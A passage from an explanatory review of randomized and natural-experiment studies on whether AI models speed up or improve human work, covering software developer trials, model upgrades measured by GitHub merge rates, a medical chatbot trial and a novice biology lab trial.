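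METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction. METR attributes most of the change to developers' higher expectations of AI, but the trial can't separate the effects of pay and expectations because both changed at once.

Other problems arose after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none. Developers using agents often worked on something unrelated while they waited, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some said AI changed which tasks they attempted, or how much testing and documentation they did.

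### How missing tasks change the result

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 60 minutes without AI. AI saves 3 minutes on six of them and 30 minutes on the other four.

| Tasks the developer submits | Total time by hand | Total time with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 600 minutes | 462 minutes | −23% |
| All but two of the tasks AI helps most | 480 minutes | 402 minutes | −16% |
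| Only the six that AI helps least | 360 minutes | 342 minutes | −5% |

Randomization can't correct this, because the tasks are missing from both groups. The trial would measure a 5% saving on the tasks it included, but the developer's saving across all tasks would be 23%. Recruiting more developers who behaved the same way would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 23%.

A different bias arises when developers abandon tasks after assignment. Suppose half the tasks take 40 minutes by hand and half take 120, and AI cuts both by a quarter. The averages should be 80 minutes without AI and 60 with it. If developers never finish half of the long tasks assigned to be done without AI, the average without AI falls to 67 minutes, and the time saving appears to be 10% instead of 25%. Adjusting for forecasts would correct most of this error, unless developers give up on the tasks that turn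 out harder than they expected.

METR thinks its estimates probably understate the speedup, but this depends on whether developers can tell which tasks AI will help with. In the first trial, developers could partly tell, even though they misjudged AI's overall effect.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tested this with METR's published data from the second trial. Across all developers, tasks took 6% less time with AI. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. For the developer who seemed to gain the most, it was 25%.

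The difference between 12% and 5% is in the direction METR's explanation predicts, but it is weak evidence. TFD gives no measure of uncertainty, and chose the one-hour cutoff partly because that cutoff produced a larger difference than others.

TFD also made a rough allowance for the missing data, assuming that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that AI helped in those cases about as much as in the most favorable cases in the sample. The result was a 20% reduction in time, roughly the average of about 10%, which allows for missing tasks alone, and nearly 30%, which starts from the developer with the largest gain.

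TFD does not present 20% as a best guess. The assumption about tasks is generous, because METR reported that up to half of developers withheld some tasks, and those tasks could make up far less than half of the total. But AI could also save more time on the missing tasks than any average in the data, as the example of two hours against 20 suggests. No reanalysis can settle this without information about the tasks developers never submitted.

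### Why the company experiments are hard to compare

Companies ran large trials before most developers depended on AI. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer. In 2022 and 2023, the companies gave randomly chosen people or teams early access to GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested code as they typed. Developers who used it completed 26% more tasks a week, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%.

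The result is imprecise even with thousands of people. At Microsoft, developers completed an average of 0.86 tasks a week, with a standard deviation of 1.49, and a typical developer completed none in most weeks. The separate estimates were 27% for Microsoft, 18% for Accenture and 54% for the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was clearly above zero.

Low take-up also shrinks the measured difference between groups. In the first two weeks, only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers with access signed up. If AI raises users' output by 26% but only 8.5% of a group use it, the group's average rises by about 2%. Reminders increased sign-ups to 42.5%, which would make the difference about 11%. Soon afterwards, developers in the control group began asking for Copilot, and Microsoft ended the experiment early, in April 2023. METR had the same problem, in a more severe form, two years later.

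A second experiment at Accenture ended early when layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Its estimate of a 39% fall in completed tasks was very uncertain, and including it would lower the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

The companies' "tasks" were pull requests, so the 26% measures the number completed, while METR measured how long each task took. If AI cuts the time per pull request by 20%, developers who code for the same number of hours will finish 25% more of them. If they spend the saved time in meetings, the count won't change. The count could also rise without any time saved if people worked longer.

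The figure also applies to developers who started using Copilot because the company offered it, and they may gain more or less than others. Most were not working alone on projects they had maintained for years. The +26% therefore differs from METR's +19% or −18% in the quantity measured, the people and the tools. The company experiments are good evidence that early autocomplete raised output in ordinary jobs, but they can't show how today's agents affect experts.

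### Would other designs work better?

METR suggests shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. People may be more willing to give up AI for a day than for months, and researchers can more easily check that they follow the rules. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), developers at a company took part in two "focus days." On the first day, one group worked without AI in the morning and with an agent in the afternoon, while another group did the reverse. This let the researchers compare each person's work under both conditions and balance out time-of-day effects. The second day's tasks were similar but not identical, so participants couldn't just repeat their earlier solutions.

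Short trials leave out long projects, where AI may help more or cause more trouble. Time limits can also distort the measured time saving. Suppose a task takes 90 minutes by hand and 45 with AI, and researchers stop everyone after an hour. If they record the unfinished task as taking 60 minutes, the 50% saving appears to be 25%. They could instead report how many people finished, but that would not measure time saved.

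If a trial uses tasks with known unaided times, nobody in it has to work without AI. Kwa and colleagues timed professionals on one such set of tasks for METR's time horizons. Researchers could give the same tasks to new people with AI and compare their times with the old ones. But without random assignment, differences between the two groups could look like an effect of AI. If the new people would take 20% less time than the original group even without AI, a useless AI will appear to save 20%.

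Previously recorded task times also become less useful as AI improves. Agents can now do many of those tasks alone, and models may have seen published ones in training. New times will be hard to collect because more experts now work with AI every day and may be slower without it than they used to be. Borg and colleagues ran their study in late 2024 and think it may be one of the last with a large sample of developers not yet fundamentally affected by AI.

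Randomizing developers instead of tasks would stop them from withholding tasks to avoid doing them by hand. But METR expects more developers to refuse to take part if they might have to go without AI for the whole study. This design would also need about eight times as many people in the power calculation's example.

Comparing two AI models addresses the refusals most directly, because every participant gets to use AI. METR combined this approach with a fixed task when it compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6. Adding another model to a running trial takes fairly little extra work, although dividing the same participants among more models makes each comparison less precise.

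To estimate the gain over working without AI, researchers would have to combine the result with an earlier trial that compared an older model with no AI. If the older model makes people 1.2 times as fast as they are without AI, and a newer one makes them 1.5 times as fast as the older one does, multiplying the ratios gives 1.8. This estimate holds only if both trials used comparable people, tasks and measures of time. If the older model instead slowed people to 0.8 times their speed without AI, the same improvement would make them only 1.2 times as fast as they are without AI.

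## Do people get more done with a higher-scoring model?

Studies that give people different AI models and compare how fast they work or how much they finish have had mixed results. In trials from 2024 and 2025, people generally worked faster with stronger models, but their gains did not rise in line with the models' scores. In a METR pilot in November 2026, people using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. A study of GitHub developers that month found that access to Fable 5 made no clear difference to how often their pull requests were merged.

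### Programmers on short tasks

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models with 243 programmers, about 80% of them computer science students. Each participant had 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as possible, with one model or with no AI. Some models answered questions in a chat window, and others suggested code as the programmer typed.

Without AI, people took 400 seconds on average to complete a task. With CodeLlama-7b, the smallest model, they took 10 seconds longer. CodeLlama-34b saved 64 seconds, GPT-4o saved 60 and GPT-3.5 saved 78, but only the GPT-3.5 result was statistically significant. No model clearly raised the number of tasks people completed. Participants finished fewer than four tasks each, so saving a minute per task would rarely have left time for another.

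The researchers compared these times with scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. For the chat models, they reported two steps up in score:

| Change of model | Rise in HumanEval score | Reduction in time per task |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b to CodeLlama-34b | 19% | 22.8% (2.8% to 38.7%) |
| CodeLlama-34b to GPT-3.5 | 85% | 8.3% (−11.2% to 24.6%) |

The larger rise in score went with the smaller saving. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain point, extra benchmark points may have little practical use. However, the intervals are wide enough that the savings could also be proportional to the rises in score. If the first step saved only 2.8%, a proportional saving for the second would be about 12.5%, well inside its interval. GPT-4o users were not clearly faster than GPT-3.5 users either, but the researchers added the GPT-4o group later, so participants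 were not randomly assigned to it.

Some of the study's tasks were algorithmic problems from HumanEval itself, and people took 11.4% longer on these with AI. They took 26.3% less time when rearranging data and 17.1% less when editing existing code. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive. One possible reason for the slowdown is that a model receives the full problem on the benchmark, but in the study it received only what the programmer typed. The programmer had to spend time explaining the problem, and might have explained it badly.

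The tool around a model can matter as much as the model. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a small sample of 20 students used both GitHub Copilot, as a chat and autocomplete assistant, and OpenHands, a coding agent. OpenHands ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Copilot users could choose that model or others of similar strength. Students got 35% more of the work correct with the agent and spent about half as much of their own time on it. A benchmark score for the model alone would have predicted little difference.

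### Professionals with larger models

Two trials by the economist Ali Merali compared models by training compute, the amount of computation used to train them. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks using one of 13 models or none. For each tenfold increase in training compute, translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators than for more skilled ones.

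In a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) reports a similar trial with more than 500 managers, consultants and data analysts, again with 13 models and a group without AI. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a report, analyzing an experiment and charting a project's schedule. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if an experienced professional rated it at least 5 out of 7.

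Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%. A tenfold increase in compute cut it by about 6%, but the second estimate is very uncertain. If compute had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least that large about 31% of the time.

The yearly figure may also be too high as a measure of progress between models. Merali dated the group without AI to November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, as if its members had used a very old model. If every model cut a 25-minute task to 20 minutes, a line drawn from the 25-minute group in 2022 to the 20-minute groups at later dates would still slope downward, even though newer models were no better than older ones. Access to a model raised base pay per minute by 81.3%, so the gain from having any AI was much larger than the gain from a year of progress.

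AI progress reduced task time most on analysis and writing, by 10.7% a year. On tasks that involved several steps with outside software, time fell by 4.8% a year, which could be due to chance. Participants had only a text chatbot that could not use such software, so the trial probably understates how much current agents would help.

The trial also allows a close comparison between a model's score and its usefulness, because graders marked the models' own answers to the same analysis and writing tasks:

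| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Strongest models alone | 5 to 6, with some above 6 |
| People with any of the models | about 4.3 |

A tenfold increase in compute raised the models' own grades by about half a point but had no detectable effect on the grades of people using them. People improved on the weaker models' output, but with the strongest models they handed in worse work than the models would have produced alone.

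Merali suggests that users settle for a fixed standard and that they can only improve on work slightly better than their own. The pay makes the fixed standard a less convincing explanation, because participants needed a grade of 5 to double their earnings and the average was lower. They may not have recognized that the model's answer was already better than their edited version. Models that scored higher on these tasks did not lead their users to produce better work, and any benefit came as time saved.

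### METR's pilot with a research task

In its 2026 pilot, METR compared two much newer models, so nobody had to work without AI. It assigned the models at random and gave everyone the same task of speeding up a script that fine-tunes an AI model, which means training an existing model further on new data. The result is easy to measure because a better script finishes sooner.

Each participant had eight hours of active human time. The speed ratio of 1.8 compares how long the two groups needed to reach the same result. The difference between the results after equal time could look much smaller. In the invented example below, the script takes 100 minutes to run at the start:

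| Active human time | Script's running time, older model | Script's running time, newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 4.4 hours | 58 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 8 hours | 50 minutes | 45 minutes |

People with the newer model get the script's runtime down to 50 minutes in 4.4 hours of work instead of eight, so they reach that target 1.8 times as fast. Yet after eight hours, their script is only 10% quicker than the other group's. The time ratio is large because progress slows once people have found the easy improvements, so the older model's users gain very little in their last hours. A different target, such as 58 minutes, would give a different ratio.

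The ratio also counts only active time. If Fable 5 ran on its own for longer stretches than Opus 4.6, the job may not have finished much sooner.

The pilot used a single task, so it cannot show how much the ratio would vary between kinds of research. Making a script faster probably suits AI well, because an agent can try a change, time the result and try again without asking a person to judge it. METR published the result as an unpolished note that received less review than its main research.

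### A natural experiment on GitHub

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied developers working on their own projects. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, a US export control directive cut off all customers' access to it for 19 days, until July 1. Most of the affected developers switched to Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

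This is a natural experiment because an outside event determined when people could use the model. Without such an event, comparisons between models can easily mislead. On seven days in July and August, developers merged 91.7% of pull requests that named Opus 4.8, the older model, and 89.2% of those that named Fable 5. When Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the gap shrank to 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. Much of the original gap came from differences between the people and projects using each model.

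The study identified which model developers used from a line that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can add to the work it helps with. It followed 297 developers who had opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 in the model's first three days. The control group was 8,908 developers who had named Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The main outcome was the seven-day merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within a week of opening.

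### Difference-in-differences

Merge rates can change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a holiday. Hua allowed for this with a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the control group's change from the change in the affected group. With invented numbers, it works like this:

| | With Fable 5 available | During the suspension | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 users | 94% | 91% | −3 points |
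| Opus 4.8 users | 92% | 90% | −2 points |

Both groups' rates fell, so something other than the suspension probably caused the shared drop of 2 points. The remaining 1-point drop is the estimated effect of losing Fable 5. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the suspension.

Hua's full calculation uses a regression:

Y = α + γ + β₀ · P0 + β₁ · P1 + β₃ · P3 + ε

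*Y* is 1 for a pull request merged within seven days and 0 otherwise. α accounts for each developer's usual merge rate, γ for anything that affected everyone on a given day, and ε for the remaining variation. The other terms apply only to Fable 5 users. *P0* is 1 before the model's release, *P1* is 1 in the three days when it was first available, and *P3* is 1 in the two weeks after it returned. Each β therefore compares one of these periods with the suspension. The effect of access is the average of the coefficients for the two periods with Fable 5, (β₁ + β₃) ÷ 2.

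The increase was 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Most alternative calculations gave similar answers, between −0.1 and +3.7 points. One was statistically significant, at +3.6 points (+0.1 to +7.1). It included pull requests that did not name a model and gave every developer equal weight.

The remaining term, β₀, compares two periods when nobody had Fable 5, so it should be close to zero if the method works. Hua's estimate was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1). The interval includes zero, but the estimate is further from zero than the main result, so the study could easily miss a true effect of one or two points.

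### Five model upgrades

Hua also compared each developer's merge rate in the week before and the week after they chose to upgrade to a new model. The analysis covered 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests.

| Upgrade | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro | Change in merge rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 10.9 points | −4.1 points (−9.7 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 4.9 points | −0.1 points (−1.9 to +1.6) |
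| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 10.0 points | −0.8 points (−2.3 to +0.7) |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 10.7 points | −1.7 points (−5.9 to +2.6) |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 18.1 points | −3.5 points (−7.8 to +0.9) |
| All five combined | | −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2) |

The combined interval is much narrower than the one from the suspension, and it nearly rules out a rise. It is little evidence that the new models made things worse, because merge rates also fell by 0.7 points among developers who did not switch. A fault in Claude Code in April also affected the week after the first of these upgrades.

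Developers chose when to switch, so other changes in their work could have hidden a benefit. For example, they might have given the new model harder tasks. Hua found no sign of this in the length of the descriptions, the number of files they mentioned or the share of work on new features. But these are rough measures of difficulty, and a week may be too short for people to learn what a new model can do.

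### What the merge rate can and cannot detect

The merge rate had little room to improve. In the week before an upgrade, developers who were about to switch had about 95% of their pull requests merged within seven days, and most had all of them merged. During the suspension, the rate among Fable 5 users was about 92%. If access to Fable 5 had halved the unmerged 8%, the merge rate would have risen by about 4 points, which is within the study's interval. The suspension therefore does not rule out a large improvement on the few pull requests that would otherwise have gone unmerged.

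The upgrades are stronger evidence on this point. Before them, 5% of pull requests went unmerged, so a 0.2-point rise in the merge rate would reduce failures by only 4%. But some of those pull requests may have failed because plans changed, and no model could have gotten them merged.

A merge is also weak evidence of quality here. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developer who opened the request also merged it 95% of the time, and 90% of the requests had no approval from anyone else. The typical pull request was merged less than half an hour after it opened. These merges show that the developer was satisfied with the code, possibly after spending a long time repairing it, whereas the maintainers in METR's SWE-bench review were judging someone else's work.

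The data don't include that repair time. Suppose a developer needs an hour to produce an acceptable change with Opus 4.8 and half an hour with Fable 5, and merges it in both cases. The merge rate is 100% with both models, although the developer works twice as fast with Fable 5. GitHub records when a pull request opens, but not when the developer started work on it.

Hua therefore checked several outcomes with more room to change:

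| Outcome | Change after upgrading |
|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per week | +2.4% (−4.9% to +10.2%) |
| Share merged within one hour | 0.0 points (−1.9 to +1.8) |
| Share with a failed automated check | +0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0) |

The weekly count is the closest of these to a measure of productivity. If developers had become 1.8 times as fast at all their pull requests and kept coding for the same number of hours, the count would have risen by 80%. The interval clearly excludes a rise that large, but it is consistent with a gain of up to 10%. It is also consistent with a larger speedup if developers used the time saved to do other work, write bigger pull requests or finish earlier.

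Hua could not reliably compare weekly counts from the suspension with the control group's. Fable 5 users did not slow down when they lost the model. They opened 4.8 pull requests a day before its release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it came back.

### How much did people use Fable 5?

The suspension study measures the effect of having access to Fable 5, which developers did not use for everything. In the first three days, 82% of the pull requests in the main analysis named Fable 5. After access returned, only 27% did. Until July 7, subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on the model, and Sonnet 5 came out the day before the suspension ended.

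Averaged over both periods, the share of pull requests naming Fable 5 was 54 percentage points higher than during the suspension. If access affected only the pull requests that used the model, the effect on those is the overall effect divided by 0.54. Hua's estimate is +2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. About 92% of pull requests were merged during the suspension, so the largest possible improvement was about 8 points, and the interval covers nearly all of that range.

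The first period also lasted only three days, so developers had little time to learn how to use Fable 5 and may have spent some of that time trying out the new model instead of doing their usual work. The later period lasted two weeks, but so few pull requests named Fable 5 that an estimate from those weeks alone ranges from −6 to +23 points per pull request.

The labels add further uncertainty. In a separate sample of merged pull requests that Claude models had helped write, only 1% named the model in the description. Those that did were merged about as often as the rest, which is reassuring. But across all the work of the Fable 5 users, Hua found the model's name on only 14% of pull requests in the first three days and 2% after its return. If developers labeled all their use of the model, a speed ratio of 1.8 would have raised total output by about 7% in the first period and 1% in the second.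 Gains that small would be hard to see in the daily counts. Developers may have used Fable 5 on unlabeled work, however, so the true share is unknown.

### Can both 2026 results be right?

METR's pilot and Hua's study seem to disagree about the same model, but they compared it with different alternatives and measured different things:

| | METR's pilot | Hua's suspension study |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative to Fable 5 | Opus 4.6 | Mostly Opus 4.8 |
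| Gap on SWE-Bench Pro | 26.6 points | 10.8 points |
| Work | One research task | Developers' own projects |
| Measure | Active time to reach the same result | Share of pull requests merged in seven days |
| Result | 1.8 times as fast | +1.4 points (−1.4 to +4.3) |

The score gap in METR's pilot was 26.6 points, about two and a half times the 10.8-point gap. If each benchmark point raised speed by the same percentage, the pilot's speed ratio of 1.8 would imply a ratio of about 1.27 for the smaller gap. This estimate is rough, because the earlier trials give little reason to expect such a steady relationship and SWE-Bench Pro has many faulty tasks.

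The kind of work probably matters more. A stronger model can keep finding ways to speed up a script, since nearly any script can run a little faster, but a bug fix is finished once the bug is gone. Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents work that the older model can already do, so the harder problems that raise a benchmark score rarely come up. The high merge rates before each upgrade support this explanation, although developers may have dropped failed attempts before opening a pull request.

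If that explanation is right, a better model would help most when people give it work the old one could not do. It could also help with easier work by needing fewer instructions and corrections, but a merge rate would not measure that gain. Hua acknowledges that measuring time saved would take a randomized trial. Such a trial could assign the two models at random, as METR did, and time developers on ordinary tasks from their own projects.

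## Does the gap appear in medicine and biology?

In 2024, researchers led by a University of Oxford team tested three chatbots on ten medical scenarios. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition 95% of the time, but members of the public using them did so less than 35% of the time. In 2025, novices in a biology laboratory were no more likely to complete a set of core tasks with AI than without it, although one of the models had beaten most virologists on troubleshooting questions. Most of the software studies timed experienced people, whereas these two trials mainly counted correct answers and finished tasks, and most of their participants had little or no training in the subject.

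### The medical trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. (LLMs are large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots.) Participants read a scenario, such as one about a persistent headache, as if it were happening to them. They chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right response to each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

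Participants in three of the groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios and the same questions directly to each model 600 times.

| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
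| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (1.45 to 2.13). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 34% of chatbot users succeeded, about 48% of the control group would have.

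Participants chose the right response about 43% of the time, with no clear difference between the groups. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time, and the models alone averaged 56%. The gap between models and people was smaller here partly because the models were less accurate.

The models and the people answered the same questions about the same scenarios, and the researchers graded both with the same answer key. This is a closer match than METR had in its developer trial. But the scoring favored longer lists, because an answer counted as correct if any condition on it was relevant. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more would have had an advantage.

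### How correct answers were lost

The average success rate was about 26 percentage points lower for what the models said in conversation than for their answers alone. It was at least another 34 points lower for the participants' final answers.

Part of the first loss came from missing information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out details the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could suggest.

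The second loss occurred when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34% of which were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were relevant, which is little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users listed the fewest relevant conditions of any group.

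In Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford lab behind the study, says AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room, while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

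The trial may understate or overstate how much chatbots help people who are ill. Participants earned £2.25 and had no symptoms of their own, so they had less reason to ask careful questions. But a frightened patient might describe symptoms less clearly than someone reading from a page. The scenarios also covered common conditions, which people may recognize without help.

### Did question sets or simulated patients predict the result?

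Bean and colleagues tested whether a simpler method could have predicted the outcome. They first gave the models 236 questions on the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but a model's score on the questions for a scenario had little relation to how well people did on that scenario when using the model. In several cases, a model scored over 80% while its users scored below 20%.

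The comparison is rough because some scenarios had few matching MedQA questions. The tinnitus scenario had six, so a single answer changed the score by 17 percentage points. Random variation of that size can hide a real relationship between MedQA scores and users' scores, but it is unlikely to explain why the MedQA scores were higher in 56 of 60 comparisons.

The researchers then replaced the participants with a model that played the patient. It read the scenario, consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the two questions. Over 300 conversations, these simulated patients did better than people on both questions, naming a relevant condition 61% of the time and choosing the right response 57% of the time.

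The simulated patients' scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. With GPT-4o, when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another in choosing a response, people scored only about 3 points higher. In naming conditions, the simulated patients' scores had no relationship to people's scores with any of the three chatbots. Real people also varied much more. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, simulated patients were either always right or always wrong in choosing a response.

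The simulation still helps explain the gap. The simulated patients scored 34 points below the models alone on naming conditions. Dividing knowledge of the symptoms and knowledge of medicine between two parties seems to lose information even when neither is human.

### The laboratory trial

In biology, a high score on a question set had raised concern that AI could help untrained people do dangerous work. METR notes that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The 94% figure is a ranking, and the test was very hard. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts scored only 22% on average, so a model could beat nearly all of them and still get many questions wrong.

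*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models helped people in a real laboratory. This was the trial with 153 novices that METR described. Participants, most of them undergraduates, worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with no instruction except safety training and a four-hour course on using AI. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 added partway through.

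The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict it, including "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions:

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Median forecast, everyone | 27% | 12% |
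| Median forecast, superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 40% | 30% |

The trial had too few successes to show much about the size of AI's effect. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If AI doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The forecasters' 27% was clearly too high, since a true rate of 27% would almost never produce four successes among 77 people. But their forecasts also implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25 (27 ÷ 12), which the interval does not exclude.

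Other measures were more favorable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was on growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. That difference could be due to chance, but those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. On 21 of 22 intermediate steps, more people in the AI group succeeded.

The researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, concludes in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that a large effect is unlikely and that measuring a small one would require a bigger sample.

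### Physical skill or bad advice?

The obvious explanation for the difference from the question sets is that laboratory work requires manual skill. Participants in both groups called YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show techniques that text can only describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users' belief that it was helping them fell, while participants without AI increasingly believed it would have helped them.

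Zhang and colleagues left out the physical part and had novices answer questions from eight biology benchmarks, with or without AI models from the same period. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as "4.16 times more accurate," but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5.

Novices with AI still generally scored lower than models working alone. On a molecular biology benchmark, novices with AI scored 25%, while a model alone scored 49%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard exam on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. That result may overstate how well the novices did, because a few participants had found the exam's questions online. The study also had only 57 participants, and the ten who did the written questions alternated between having AI and not having it, without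 random assignment.

Bad advice was another obstacle in the laboratory. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the AI users' transcripts and notebooks for one of the core tasks, which began with planning that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as getting a key part of the plan right. The reanalysis found that only 29 people's last attempt used a plan that could have worked.

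Twelve people completed this task, or 21% of 56. That figure makes the hands-on work look like the main barrier, but the twelve were 41% of the 29 people who planned well. An average novice's true rate could be lower than 41%, because people who planned well may also have been better at the hands-on part. AI models also gave wrong advice on work that required no physical skill, despite their high scores on question sets.

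Benchmark questions may have hidden this weakness because experts write them in precise technical language. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models did much worse when the prompts were poor. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice a wrong answer. On the cell-growing task, the heaviest AI users were not clearly more successful than the rest.

### Would newer models do better?

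The models in the medical trial are more than two years old, and most in the laboratory trial are about a year and a half old. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of either trial with current models, although Active Site intends to repeat its own.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held novices back, and they think a new trial could find a larger benefit. The forecasters were more cautious. After learning the 2025 result, they predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before the reanalysis showed how much of the problem came from wrong advice.

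Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested how well five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judge how urgently a patient needs care. They used exam-style questions and messages written the way a patient might write them. The patient-style messages make the test more realistic, but no patients took part, so it cannot show whether people would understand or follow the advice.

Tan, Thompson and colleagues at Google (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, had 802 US adults use a chatbot to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some used a version that followed a structured set of steps, and others used the same model with minimal instructions. Both clinicians and participants rated the structured version higher. This supports a suggestion by Bean and colleagues that chatbots should ask for the important facts, as doctors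 do, because patients may not know which symptoms matter. But every participant used AI, so the trial does not show whether either version was better than no AI. Clinicians' ratings did not clearly correlate with participants' ratings, so a benchmark based on expert review could miss what users find helpful.

### What the two trials mean for experts

The medical trial shows more clearly than the software studies could that a large gap can arise without differences in task difficulty or grading standards, though such differences may add to it. The trial used the same tasks and answer key throughout, and adding a person still removed most of a model's advantage.

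Experts should lose less of a model's accuracy when they consult it, because they know which details matter and can more easily recognize a bad suggestion. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. On one case, a disease of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with the model succeeded, compared with none of those without it. The students had enough training to use the model's advice and still had a lot to gain from it.

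More medical training does not guarantee a larger benefit from AI. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In another, AI did not improve radiologists' reading of chest X-rays. Experts have more reason to trust their own judgment, which helps them reject the AI's mistakes but can also lead them to reject its correct answers.

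Neither trial can show how much AI changes an expert researcher's speed. If an expert would have reached the right answer without AI, the only possible gain is time, which a count of correct answers doesn't measure. The developers in METR's first trial could already do their tasks without AI, and using it slowed them down. METR says trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run than the one with novices, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure.

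## Why can time saved differ from value gained?

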